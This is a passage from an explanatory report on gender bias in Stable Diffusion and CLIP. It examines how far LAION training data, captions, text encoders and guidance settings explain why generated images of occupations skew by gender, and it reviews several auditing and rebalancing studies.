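The researchers also addressed the mismatch between prompts and captions by using the captions from their original sample as prompts. They generated ten images from each caption, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

Much of this drop is unsurprising, because more than half of the captions indicated which gender to draw. For those captions, the generated person had the same perceived gender as the person in the training image 98.41% of the time. The remaining captions are a better test, and amplification for them was still low, at 2.05 points, although the researchers could rule out zero in both cases.

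The model might have done well because it had memorised these captions and their pictures. To check, the researchers prompted it with paraphrases of the captions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. With these prompts, amplification was 0.69 points for all captions and 2.49 for those without a stated gender, so memorised wording explains little of the result.

This is good evidence that the text encoder, the network and guidance together add little imbalance when a prompt is as detailed as a training caption, but it is weaker evidence about short prompts. A caption can reveal gender without a gender word, as in the paper's example of a "muscular bearded athlete". The software that inferred gender from first names probably works less well for non-Western names, so some captions in the supposedly neutral group may also have named a recognisable man or woman. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer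 at work" contains no such clues, so the gender of the person in the image depends on what the model associates with engineers.

Labelling errors could also account for a good part of the remaining 2.05-point gap if they mostly went in one direction. CLIP disagreed with the human majority on 2% of the checked images, an error rate too low to produce the 12.57-point gap. The human check also makes it unlikely that CLIP's double role, as labeller and text encoder, had a large effect on the study as a whole. However, the check covered only 200 images across 62 occupations, so it cannot rule out a large effect for a particular job.

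### Occupations that switched sides

The amplification formula fails when the majority gender in an occupation differs between the training images and the generated ones. Women were 58.6% of the dentists in the training images but 41.4% of those version 1.4 generated for the "face" prompt. Both figures are 8.6 points from an even split, so the formula gives zero although the majority changed from women to men.

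The researchers left an occupation out of their averages if its majority gender differed between the training data and the generated images. Nine occupations differed for all four prompts in version 1.4, and six did in version 1.5. Others differed for only some prompts. According to a count from the paper's table, each prompt's uncorrected average for version 1.4 leaves out 14 to 20 of the 62 occupations in total.

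Restoring the excluded occupations would hardly change the average, which would rise from 10.24 to 10.80 points for the "face" prompt. The exclusions matter more for the claim that the model reflects its training data. Among the 14 occupations excluded for that prompt, the share of women in the generated images differed from the share in the training images by an average of 30 points, compared with 12 points among the other 48. The share of women fell from 65.2% in the training images to 18.3% in the generated images for supervisors, and rose from 30.2% to 82.5% for surgeons.

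The researchers conclude on their poster that "models actually match the training data distribution quite well". The match is poor for supervisors and surgeons, at least before the caption corrections. The paper's tables list only uncorrected training shares for individual occupations, so it is unclear how much of these differences the corrections would remove. Labelling errors might also explain part of the surgeon result, since caps and masks hide much of a face.

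Whether an occupation switches sides depends partly on its training share, which changes with the comparison set. An occupation could have 53% women in the full sample but 45% once gendered captions are removed, which would move it into or out of the average. The four averages in the table above may therefore cover slightly different occupations, and that difference could explain part of the fall from 12.57 to 4.35 points.

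Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel, so the average can be near zero even when individual jobs have large mismatches. For managers, version 1.4 generated a higher share of women than the training images contained (20.6% against 13.0% for the "face" prompt). This counts as negative amplification and offsets positive amplification in other jobs.

### Choosing training images by appearance

The comparison also changes if researchers choose training images without using captions. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (*Fair Diffusion*, 2023) used CLIP to find LAION images that resembled the text "A photo of the face of a ..." followed by an occupation. This gave them 1.83 million images for more than 150 occupations. They then generated 250 images for each occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same text, and labelled gender in both sets with FairFace.

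They treated a difference of up to four points as a match. By that standard, the model amplified the imbalance in 56% of occupations, matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. Under roughly the same rule, the uncorrected results of Seshadri, Singh and Elazar for version 1.5 and the "face" prompt show amplification in about 70% of their occupations. The two studies used different lists of occupations and different gender classifiers, so the method of choosing images may explain only part of this gap.

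Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* that a caption search can miss relevant images, such as a picture of an engineer whose caption gives only her name. A search by appearance can find that picture, but Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP associates men more closely with engineering than women, which could affect the images it finds. They set a low similarity threshold to reduce this problem.

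The caption search is better for studying what the model learned about the word "engineer", because pictures whose captions never mention the job have little influence on that word. To study how engineers appear across LAION as a whole, a search by appearance is better.

The same model can therefore appear faithful to its training data or biased, depending on the comparison set. Stable Diffusion draws women engineers less often than they appear in LAION, counting all the images whose captions name the job. Using only captions like the prompt is a better test of whether the network distorted what it learned, and it shows much less distortion than the first comparison suggests. The second comparison attributes much of the gap to the captions, which are part of the training data, rather than to the network.

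### What later researchers made of the result

Later papers do not always report the correction. Smith and colleagues cite the study in their 2026 survey as an example of amplification. They report that the share of women among engineers falls from 25% to 10%, but not that captions explain most of the average gap. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) cites the study only for the observation that Stable Diffusion amplifies the biases in its data. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with *Fair Diffusion* and call the evidence inconclusive.

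Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, accept that the mismatch between captions and prompts explains much of the apparent amplification. They asked whether the settings used to generate an image could change the imbalance in an already trained model. They did not repeat the comparison with LAION, which they considered too complex for their purposes.

In experiments with other image generators, changing the generation settings changed the amount of bias. In small models trained on faces or coloured digits, low guidance produced less bias than the training data contained, and high guidance produced more. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated portraits of lawyers, the share labelled male ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number of sampling steps. That 3.8-point spread is nearly as large as the 4.35 points of amplification left in version 1.4 after both corrections.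 Seshadri, Singh and Elazar used one guidance scale and 50 sampling steps throughout, so some of the remaining gap may come from these settings.

The network itself may also contribute. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models without captions, so a mismatch between captions and prompts could not explain their results. They first used handwritten sixes and nines, with nine times as many sixes. A shallow network roughly reproduced these proportions, while deeper ones produced too many sixes. A shallow network with about as many parameters as the deepest one did not show the same effect, which suggests that depth matters more than size. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.32% of the people are women, deeper models generated women even more often, and the researchers report amplification of 12.82 points.

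Zhang and colleagues also trained diffusion models on CelebA without captions or guidance, and found a smaller effect. In their large model, the average difference between training and generated images was 0.71 points for a group of traits that included gender. Their small model, which had fewer channels in its network, showed larger differences. The two studies varied different aspects of the network, so they could both be right. Together they suggest that a diffusion model can amplify an imbalance without captions, but that a well-trained one may do so only slightly. Neither study shows how much Stable Diffusion's network adds.

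### Captions as a cause

The comparison of 62 occupations supports the claim that Stable Diffusion 1 learned much of its gender imbalance from LAION. When the prompt is a training caption, the model generates men and women in nearly the same proportions as in the matching training images. When the prompt is short and neutral, the proportions move closer to those in training images with similar captions. One would expect both findings if the training data were the main cause.

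The comparison does not prove that the training data caused Stable Diffusion's gender bias, because Seshadri, Singh and Elazar observed a finished model and never changed its training. They acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of LAION from that of CLIP's text encoder.

Retraining the model on the same images with the gender words removed from their captions would test the role of captions more directly. The model would then learn "engineer" from pictures once captioned "female engineer". If selective mention of gender causes the gap, the share of women among generated engineers should rise towards the 20.6% in the training sample. The share should change much less if the text encoder or the network is the cause. The researchers recommend rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which they expect to reduce amplification, but they did not train a model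 to test this.

Users get the same pictures whatever the source of the gap. None of version 1.4's pictures of engineers "at work" that passed the researchers' checks showed a woman, although women were about a fifth of the engineers in the training sample. People who want pictures of women engineers have to mention women in the prompt, as many of LAION's captions do.

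## Two hundred million people labelled in LAION-400M

The comparison of 62 occupations used a few hundred training images for each job. It could not show how many men and women a whole LAION dataset contains, or whether the data and the model also match for words other than common jobs. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender of almost everyone they could detect in LAION's first dataset. They then compared the labels with Stable Diffusion's images for more than 2,000 words that describe people, including "sailor", "client" and "homeowner".

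The team worked from a copy of the images collected in September 2022, when 375.7 million of the original image-text pairs (90.7%) were still available. Dead links therefore affect this work less than they would affect a download started today. The team has published the location of each person in each image, but it shares the gender labels only with researchers who request them and accept its terms of use.

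### How the researchers labelled gender

The researchers first used a program called YOLO11 to draw a box around every person it detected. They kept even doubtful detections because they preferred false alarms to missed people. This gave them about 277 million boxes. They also tested YOLO11 on Phase and FACET, two collections in which people's positions had already been checked by hand. It found 98% of the marked people in Phase and 95% in FACET. It did slightly better on men in Phase and slightly better on women in FACET, so it probably did not distort the gender count much.

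Many of the boxes were tiny, since LAION-400M's images measure only 256 by 256 pixels. To decide which to discard, the researchers shrank 1,286 hand-labelled pictures in stages and compared the software's gender labels with the human ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the shorter side of a picture was 30 pixels, the better of two programs still agreed with the human label about 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The researchers dropped every box with a side below 30 pixels, which left 199,931,986 boxes in 107,545,236 images.

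They then used three vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to label a sample of 3 million boxes. The models were InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Each chose from "only male", "only female", "both" and "unclear", with the options in random order. All three gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for three or more labellers, was 0.735. The researchers attribute the disagreement over men and women to the lack of a clear standard for what counts as a visual sign of gender.

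The researchers chose 25,000 boxes for each answer from those on which the models agreed. The models agreed on "both" too rarely to supply that many, partly because LLaVA hardly ever gave that answer. For that category, the researchers replaced LLaVA with another model and accepted the agreement of two models out of three for about a quarter of the images. They used the resulting 100,000 boxes to train and test a smaller classifier, which then labelled the full dataset.

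The classifier was right on 97.2% of 10,000 boxes set aside for testing. That figure is probably too high for LAION-400M as a whole, because the test boxes were mostly ones on which three models had already agreed, and ambiguous pictures were left out. The classifier matched human labels 95% of the time on Phase and 90% on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues think the lower score reflects mistakes in FACET's labels, since every other model they tried also disagreed with 10% to 13% of those labels.

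The classifier recognised 97% of the test boxes labelled female and 96% of those labelled male, so its error rates for the two groups were nearly equal, unlike DeepFace's on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### Men and women in the dataset

About 42% of the boxes (roughly 84 million) showed men and 35% (roughly 70 million) showed women. The other 23% contained people of both genders or had no clear label. Men made up about 55% of the boxes labelled as showing either men or women.

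Girrbach and colleagues write that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender. It may contribute, but a 55 to 45 split is far too small to explain why a model draws only men for some jobs. Kim and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5's prediction for an empty prompt leans towards men, while FLUX.2's leans towards women. They suggest LAION as a possible reason, and an overall majority of men in the training data would fit that suggestion.

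Men also outnumber women in other web datasets. The researchers ran their software on CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs from the web, and found a similar balance among the 12.4 million people it detected. Women were a smaller share, about 38%, in the filtered DataComp images that Hong and colleagues examined, but that audit was limited to pictures with a single face.

The balance of men and women varies widely from word to word. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words connected with crime and found that men appeared with them 57% more often than expected from their overall share. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those about men were negative, compared with 21% of those about women.

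### Captions and the people they describe

About 17% of the images with people, or some 18 million, show both men and women. Each caption applies to the whole image, so if a photograph captioned "engineer explains new bridge to mayor" shows a man and a woman, the training data doesn't identify which of them is the engineer. The model learns to connect "engineer" with a scene that contains both.

Most of the remaining images show only one gender, so a model can easily connect the words in the caption with that gender. But the person pictured may not be the one the word describes. A wedding photographer's website might caption a picture of a bride "wedding photographer", and a search for "photographer" would then count the bride. A model is also trained on many other pictures with that word, including some of people holding cameras, so the gender split among the photographers it generates may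 differ from the count.

The researchers also produced a new description of every labelled person. They drew a red frame around each person and prompted a larger version of InternVL to describe whoever was inside it. These descriptions could help later researchers work out who is who in a group photograph. But Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on them, so the comparison with models had to use the original captions.

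### Comparing the dataset with the models

The words for people came from two earlier studies. One compiled 3,488 social categories, including occupations and other roles, to study gender in image search. The other listed 405 words in areas such as appearance and healthcare. The researchers kept words that were in a standard English dictionary database and appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

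For each word, they took the images whose captions contained it and kept those that showed only women or only men. They measured imbalance in the data as the share of the remaining images that showed women.

They then generated pictures with versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, using the prompt "A picture of a ..." followed by the word. They kept only pictures that showed exactly one person whose gender InternVL3-2B could label. For each word they continued until they had 100 usable pictures or had generated 500. They measured imbalance in the model by the share of women in the usable pictures.

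The two measures tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.80 for both versions. R², which measures how well a straight line predicts the model's shares from those in the data, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

The researchers ran a parallel test on CLIP. They took a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men, and compared each word c with both:

d(c) = [average similarity of c to F − average similarity of c to M] / s

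Here s is the standard deviation of the word's similarity to all the pictures. A positive result means CLIP places the word closer to women. OpenCLIP, a project that builds open versions of CLIP, trained the tested models on LAION-400M, so in this case the audited dataset was also the training set.

For one of these models, R² was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets. The model, its training data and the words were the same each time, so a good part of the variation came from the choice of test pictures. The researchers found the same pattern across 12 CLIP models. The match was weaker for the second list of words, probably because many of the words on it, such as general adjectives, often describe things other than people.

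### What an R² of 0.64 means

The formula is:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For each word, y is the share of women in the generated pictures and ŷ is the share predicted by the best-fitting straight line. The average of y across all words is ȳ. R² is 1 when every word falls exactly on the line, and 0 when the line predicts no better than using the average for every word.

The invented example below covers four jobs and four models. The first column of figures gives the share of women in the training images, and the other four give the share of women in the images each model generated.

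| Job | Training images | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chef | 40% | 40% | 35% | 20% | 60% |
| Teacher | 60% | 60% | 65% | 30% | 40% |
| Nurse | 80% | 80% | 95% | 40% | 80% |
| **R²** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

Model A reproduces the share of women in the training data for each job. Model B makes every gender imbalance 50% larger. Model C draws women half as often as they appear in the data, so even its nurses are mostly men. All three have a perfect R², because the share of women in the training data for each job exactly predicts the differences between jobs in each model's images.

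Model D has the same overall share of women as the data and, by the formula used for the 62 occupations, no bias amplification. It scores 0.64 because it swaps the figures for chefs and teachers. The straight line predicts 42% women among its chefs and 58% among its teachers, and both predictions are off by 18 points.

The R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion means that imbalance in LAION-400M predicts 64% of the variation between words, measured in squared distances from the average. It does not show that the data caused 64% of the bias. A model that doubled the share of men for every word could have just as high an R² as one that copied its data. R² leaves out the slope and position of the line, which a researcher would need to detect exaggeration.

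The paper's abstract states that 60–70% of gender bias in the models "can be linearly explained" by direct co-occurrence, meaning how often a word appears in captions of images of women or men. "Explained" is the usual statistical term for this kind of fit, but many readers will take it to mean "caused". The revised paper's conclusion uses the clearer word "predicted".

R² also depends on which words are included. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated the CLIP test with 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, imbalance in the data only weakly predicted imbalance in the model. Nearly all the crime words leaned towards men in both the dataset and CLIP. The researchers attributed the poor fit to the small number of words, but words that lean the same way also leave less variation to predict. R² can be high across thousands of words even when predictions are poor within a narrow group, such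 as technical jobs.

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 have similar R² scores, although version 1.4 had much more training, on images selected partly for their aesthetic scores. This suggests that the selection did little to change how well LAION-400M predicts the differences between words. The selection could still have raised or lowered the share of women for most words, because an even shift across words would leave R² unchanged.

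### Words that lean towards women in the data and men in the pictures

The points lie unevenly around a straight line. Girrbach and colleagues think the relationship in Stable Diffusion follows an S-shaped curve, in which a moderate imbalance in the data becomes an extreme one in the generated pictures. That would be a form of bias amplification, affecting many more words than the 62 occupations.

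Guidance could produce such a curve. If a model given an empty prompt produces men and women equally often, the arithmetic described earlier pushes the percentages for words near 50% sharply apart, while percentages already near 0% or 100% can change little.

But this does not explain why many words whose training images mostly show women still produced mainly images of men. If the empty prompt leans towards men, as Kim and colleagues found for version 1.5, the same arithmetic would push a word with a female majority further towards women. Something else must have shifted the images for these words towards men. One possible cause is the text encoder, which places neutral prompts closer to masculine ones. Another is captions like the wedding photographer's, which add women to the count for a word without teaching the model that the word describes them.

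CLIP was similarly skewed towards men. Words that appeared about equally often with men and women in LAION-400M tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and words strongly associated with men in the data were even more strongly associated with them in the model.

The researchers also fitted a curve, a third-degree polynomial, instead of a straight line, but this raised R² by only one to three percentage points. More complicated curves added little. Any such curve makes the same prediction for two words with equal shares in the training data, even if their pictures differ greatly, so most of the unpredicted variation must come from something other than those shares.

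### Why the match does not prove a cause

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues assume that the two datasets connect words with men and women in similar proportions. This is reasonable, since LAION built both from Common Crawl's web pages with much the same method. But Girrbach and colleagues also cite a reason to doubt it. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) found that OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B had twice the gender skew of those trained on LAION-400M. The first version of Stable Diffusion was first trained on the English part of LAION-5B, which is close to LAION-2B.

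Gender imbalances in LAION-400M predict gender bias in Stable Diffusion about as well as they predict it in the CLIP models that were actually trained on LAION-400M. One explanation is that all large collections of English web images contain similar imbalances. If most photographs of mechanics on the web show men, then LAION-400M, LAION-5B and the unpublished data behind OpenAI's CLIP will all contain mostly male mechanics. Stable Diffusion could have learned the association from its training images, from OpenAI's text encoder or from both, and LAION-400M would predict the result in every case.

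The CLIP test is stronger evidence because the models had no other main source of images and captions. But the researchers did not retrain the models on changed data, so the test cannot show how much doing so would change CLIP's associations.

The labelling may also make the match look closer than it is. InternVL3-2B labelled the generated pictures, and its answers were among those used to train the classifier that labelled the training images. If it tends to mistake women in hard hats for men, it will raise the measured share of men for "welder" in both sets of images. The agreement with human labels suggests that such errors are uncommon, but the checks used general collections of images of people and did not test each word.

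Other errors scatter the points and lower R², making the match look weaker regardless of what the model has learned. Words were included if they appeared in at least 100 captions, but only about 29% of the images in the researchers' copy contained a labelled person. The training share for some rare words may depend on around 30 images, which gives a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points. Some words also have other meanings or are surnames, so a search for "baker" can return people called Baker.

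Captions that state a person's gender create a similar difficulty. In the study of 62 occupations, leaving out these captions cut the average amplification considerably. Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption that contained a given word, including captions with phrases such as "female mechanic", although their prompts did not mention gender. Counting only captions that resemble the prompts might predict the model's output better, but would leave too few images for many of the rarer words.

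The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive. More than half of the boxes had no clear label for race. White, the largest labelled group, made up about 28% of boxes, around four times as many as the next largest group. Too few images of people from the other groups had captions containing the test words. The gender result is therefore little evidence of whether racial bias passes from data to models in the same way.

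### Indirect co-occurrence and the unpredicted remainder

Girrbach and colleagues note that a model's bias also depends on indirect co-occurrence, where a word becomes associated with one gender through other words. Suppose the images captioned "engineer" show equal numbers of men and women, and many of the captions also mention a construction site. If most other pictures of construction sites show men, a model may learn to draw engineers on construction sites and therefore draw them as men. A direct count for "engineer" would give 50% women and would not reveal this indirect association.

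Researchers have studied this effect for longer in text, using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) reports that in one common embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Neither job involves either sport. The paper concludes that removing people's names from a dataset would probably not remove its biases, because words like these can stand in for gender or race.

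Indirect links are hard to measure in text because most words do not appear near an explicit sign of gender. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) proposes counting how often two words appear together when one of them is also near a gendered word, but notes that most pairs occur near neither "he" nor "she". The LAION-400M labels partly avoid this problem because they are based on the pictures. A researcher could count the men and women in all images whose captions mention a construction site, even if none of those captions mentioned gender.

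Indirect links are less certain to improve the predictions. Rekabsaz and West (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, compared direct and indirect measures of gender bias for occupations in text. The direct measure matched US employment figures more closely, and they argue that the indirect one brings in unrelated concepts. But they were predicting the make-up of the workforce. A model might pick up the unrelated concepts too, so the indirect measure could still help predict its output.

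Girrbach and colleagues left this test for future work and suggested using label propagation, which passes an association step by step from one word to the words connected with it. They also note that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, might change how strongly a model takes on an imbalance, as might the way the training program samples its data. To check this for CLIP, they would have had to train it from scratch.

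In their conclusion, the researchers attribute "a significant portion of bias" to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or to amplification by the models. Their results do not show how large any of these effects is. The 36% of variation that the line fails to predict for Stable Diffusion 1.1 also reflects labelling errors, small samples and words with several meanings. It does not capture all of the amplification, because if a model exaggerated every imbalance by the same proportion, the results would still lie on the line.

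If indirect links are strong, balancing the images for a single word may not be enough to balance what a model draws. Including equal numbers of men and women captioned "engineer", for example, would not change the other pictures of construction sites. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) makes the related point that, in machine learning generally, balancing a dataset does not always remove the dependency it was meant to remove, and that the outcome depends on what causes what in the data.

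## Experiments that change the data or examine one component

Girrbach and colleagues found a close match between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion, but that match could exist even if much of the model's bias came from its text encoder. To test whether the training images caused an imbalance, a researcher would have to train the same image generator twice, changing only the data, and compare the pictures.

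### Two models that differ only in their data

Let W(D) be the share of women among the engineers drawn by a model trained on dataset D. If D′ is the same dataset with a different proportion of women among its engineers, the effect of the change is:

effect = W(D′) − W(D)

Suppose the first model draws engineers as women 5% of the time, and a second model, trained on data in which half the engineers are women, does so 45% of the time. The first model was 45 points short of an even split. The imbalance among engineers in its training data accounts for 40 of those points, and something else accounts for the other five.

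The answer depends on which change the researcher makes. Replacing some of the men with women might have a large effect, while deleting the word "female" from captions might have a small one, and both are changes to the training data. Whatever the change, the researcher has to hold the following fixed:

- the design and size of the network, and its text encoder
- the number of training images and training steps
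- the guidance scale, the number of sampling steps and the starting noise
- the prompts and the method of labelling gender

Two training runs on identical data give slightly different models because the network's starting values and the order of the images are random. If measured bias typically differs by three points between such runs, a two-point difference between datasets may be due to chance, so each dataset needs several runs. Changing only the gender balance is also hard. Deleting pictures of men makes the dataset smaller, copying pictures of women adds duplicates, and new photographs of women may differ from the old ones in age, setting or style.

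Experiments on sampling settings are much easier to control. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the guidance scale as the one thing they change. They reuse the same starting noise at every scale, so if a man becomes a woman between two pictures, the scale must be responsible. They also calculate a margin of error for the largest gap between the generated share and a target share:

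margin = √[ln(2K/α) / 2N]

Here K is the number of guidance scales, N is the number of images at each scale and α is the accepted chance of error. With five scales and a 5% chance of error, a margin of five percentage points requires about 1,060 images per scale. Anyone with the model and a fast computer can produce these images. Running the same test on training data requires training a new model for every dataset.

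### CLIP trained on rebalanced data

The largest experiment of this kind used CLIP models instead of image generators. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 of them, each on one billion image–text pairs from WebLI, a web collection. They varied model size and used three random seeds for each set-up.

They compared the original data with two altered versions. In the first, they evened out the numbers of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. In the second, they also removed correlations between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases, which they called proxies. They did this because of the kind of indirect link described earlier, such as one between pilots and men through cockpit machinery.

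The researchers measured an overall lean by showing CLIP about 8,000 general photographs and comparing the average probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". For occupations, they used three collections of pictures of people and calculated:

association bias = average over occupations of |p(job | man) − p(job | woman)|

Here p(job | man) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the job's name rather than to an empty text, averaged over pictures of men.

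Balancing the data reduced both kinds of bias, which is good causal evidence that gender proportions in web data contribute to CLIP's bias. Longer training on the original data did not reduce the overall lean, and it strengthened the association with occupations.

Removing the proxies reduced the overall lean further, but it left more association bias than balancing gender and occupation alone. This seems to be evidence against indirect links as a cause, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the procedure could not satisfy both the original requirements and the extra ones. If so, the occupations were less well balanced in that version, and we cannot separate the effect of removing the proxies from that of the poorer balance.

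In some runs, the researchers switched between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of the training. The model's overall lean mostly followed whichever data came last, even if that data made up only the final tenth. Association bias depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data, regardless of order. Nobody has shown that diffusion models behave the same way. If they do, Stable Diffusion 1.4's overall lean would mostly reflect the aesthetic subsets used late in its training, while its link between "engineer" and men would reflect everything it was trained on.

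The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Balancing removed about 10% of the examples, so the models saw some of the remaining ones twice, though the researchers do not expect this to have affected the results. Balancing also changed the mix of pictures with and without people. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" to make a model behave fairly in later uses.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and these tests used both, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) tried to locate the bias by debiasing one encoder at a time. Debiasing CLIP's text encoder left a gender gap of 0.052 on the paper's measure, while debiasing the image encoder removed the gap. Some of the bias that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reduced may therefore have been in the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use. The pattern differed in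 PaliGemma 2, another model that handles images and text, where the text side was the main source of bias.

### Small diffusion models trained on faces

Small diffusion models take little enough compute that researchers can train them on sets of faces with a known gender ratio. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained one on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from Flickr, 55.3% of them women's. Women made up 58% of the faces it generated. They trained another on 28,760 faces from FairFace, 51.4% of them men's, and men made up 54% of its output. Each model increased the majority gender's share by slightly less than three percentage points.

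They generated as many faces as each training set contained, so chance in sampling explains less than a point of either difference. But the two datasets differ in much more than gender, and each result comes from a single model.

Perera and Patel then held the gender ratio at 50% and varied the number of training images from 300 to 10,000. The models trained on 300 and 10,000 images from FFHQ generated mostly women, the one trained on 1,000 generated more men, and those trained on 700 and 5,000 stayed close to even. Since the ratio was fixed, something else caused these differences, perhaps the choice of photographs in each subset or random variation in training. The researchers averaged over five rounds of generation, which reduces chance differences between batches of pictures but not between training runs.

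*Gaussian Harmony* (2023) also reports that a diffusion model trained on a balanced set of FairFace images generated more men than its training data contained. Balanced training data therefore does not guarantee balanced output. The type of model matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models and BigGAN, an older kind of image generator, on the same pictures, the shares of various traits shifted more in BigGAN.

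These models can show whether a network roughly reproduces the proportions in its training photographs, and in the two full face sets it does so to within a few percentage points. They had no captions, prompts or text encoders, so they cannot show how the word "engineer" becomes associated with a gender.

### *Fair Diffusion* and the parts of Stable Diffusion

Friedrich and colleagues examined the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately, without retraining any of them. They compared the model's pictures with those in LAION, and they tested CLIP with a method that measures whether pictures of men are closer to a given theme than pictures of women are.

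Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of the work, set out the calculation. For each picture w of a person, they took its average cosine similarity to one set of images A, such as engineering, and subtracted its average similarity to another set B, such as caregiving:

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

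They then compared men with women:

d = [average s for men − average s for women] / standard deviation of s

The difference was 0.57 standard deviations for engineering against caregiving, 0.63 for science against arts and 0.58 for career against family. In each case CLIP placed men closer to the first theme, and the difference was statistically significant.

This test used CLIP's image encoder, so it is only indirect evidence about the text encoder that Stable Diffusion uses. Finding the same bias in the dataset, CLIP and the generated pictures also does not identify its cause. The researchers say that the shift between LAION and the output is hard to attribute to any one component.

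*Fair Diffusion* tests an intervention on sampling. For each picture, the researchers kept the prompt and starting noise unchanged and added guidance either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse, chosen at random. The median share of women moved to within four points of an even split, both for occupations with mostly women in LAION and for those with mostly men. The network can evidently draw both men and women in most of these jobs, so its usual one-sided output does not come from an inability to draw one gender. The intervention does not explain why the network favours one gender by default.

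### Replacing the text encoder

A more direct test of the text encoder is to replace it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *SANER* (2024) describes replacing the original text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a debiased version of CLIP's. Human workers labelled the gender of people in the resulting pictures of occupations. The researchers also checked whether the model still generated the right gender when a prompt specified one, because an encoder that could no longer distinguish men from women would be of little use.

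*LightFair* compared the bias in the encoded text with the bias in the pictures for six occupations, and found that debiasing the encoder made the pictures less biased. The numbers that the encoder produces for a neutral prompt therefore affect the gender of the people in the pictures. But the image-making network learned from LAION what to draw for those numbers, so the encoder's effect depends on the training images.

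A full test would combine both changes and train four models. The invented figures below give the share of women among the engineers each one draws:

| | Original text encoder | Debiased text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| **Original images** | 10% | 20% |
| **Balanced images** | 35% | 50% |

Here, balancing the images adds 25 points with the original encoder but 30 with the debiased one, so the images account for 25 or 30 points of the 40-point rise from the first model to the last, depending on which change comes first. When causes interact like this, the share of the bias that "comes from the data" has no single value. Experiments that replace the encoder in a finished model cover only the top row, and only roughly, because the network never trained with the new encoder.

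### Changing the guidance

Kim and colleagues separate the effect of guidance from the rest of the model with a simple subtraction:

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_ref) + (Q_ref − T)

Q_w is the share of women at guidance scale w, Q_ref is the share at a reference scale, and T is the target, which can be an even split or the share in the training data. They call the first bracket guidance bias and the second model bias. For a standard model, the reference scale is 1, where guidance has no effect.

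Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in the training data, 25% of those generated at a guidance scale of 1, and 12% of those generated at the default scale. Guidance then accounts for 13 of the 18 percentage points of amplification, and the model accounts for the other 5.

Kim and colleagues also tested their explanation for why guidance in FLUX.2 favours men. They shifted the model's empty prompt towards men without changing the network or the user's prompt. Before the change, guidance raised the share of women only for prompts that already produced more than about 63% women. Afterwards, the threshold was 50%. This is strong evidence that the prediction for an empty prompt causes part of the bias towards men.

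Adjusting the empty prompt separately for each occupation nearly halved the average variation across guidance scales, to 8.4 points. But at the worst scale for each occupation, the pictures were still an average of 36 points from an even split, down from 44.3. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same figure fell only from 32.5 to 30.8, partly because the researchers tested that model at scales of 2.5 and above, and guidance has most of its effect at lower scales.

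The number of sampling steps can also matter. When Roos and colleagues increased it for pictures of lawyers, the share of men kept rising after the image quality score had levelled off. They ask which setting reveals what a model has really learned, and suggest a very large number of steps. Anyone comparing two models trained on different data would have to use the same number of steps for both.

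None of these guidance and sampling experiments required access to the training data, so researchers can run them on any model whose weights they can download.

### Fine-tuning on new images

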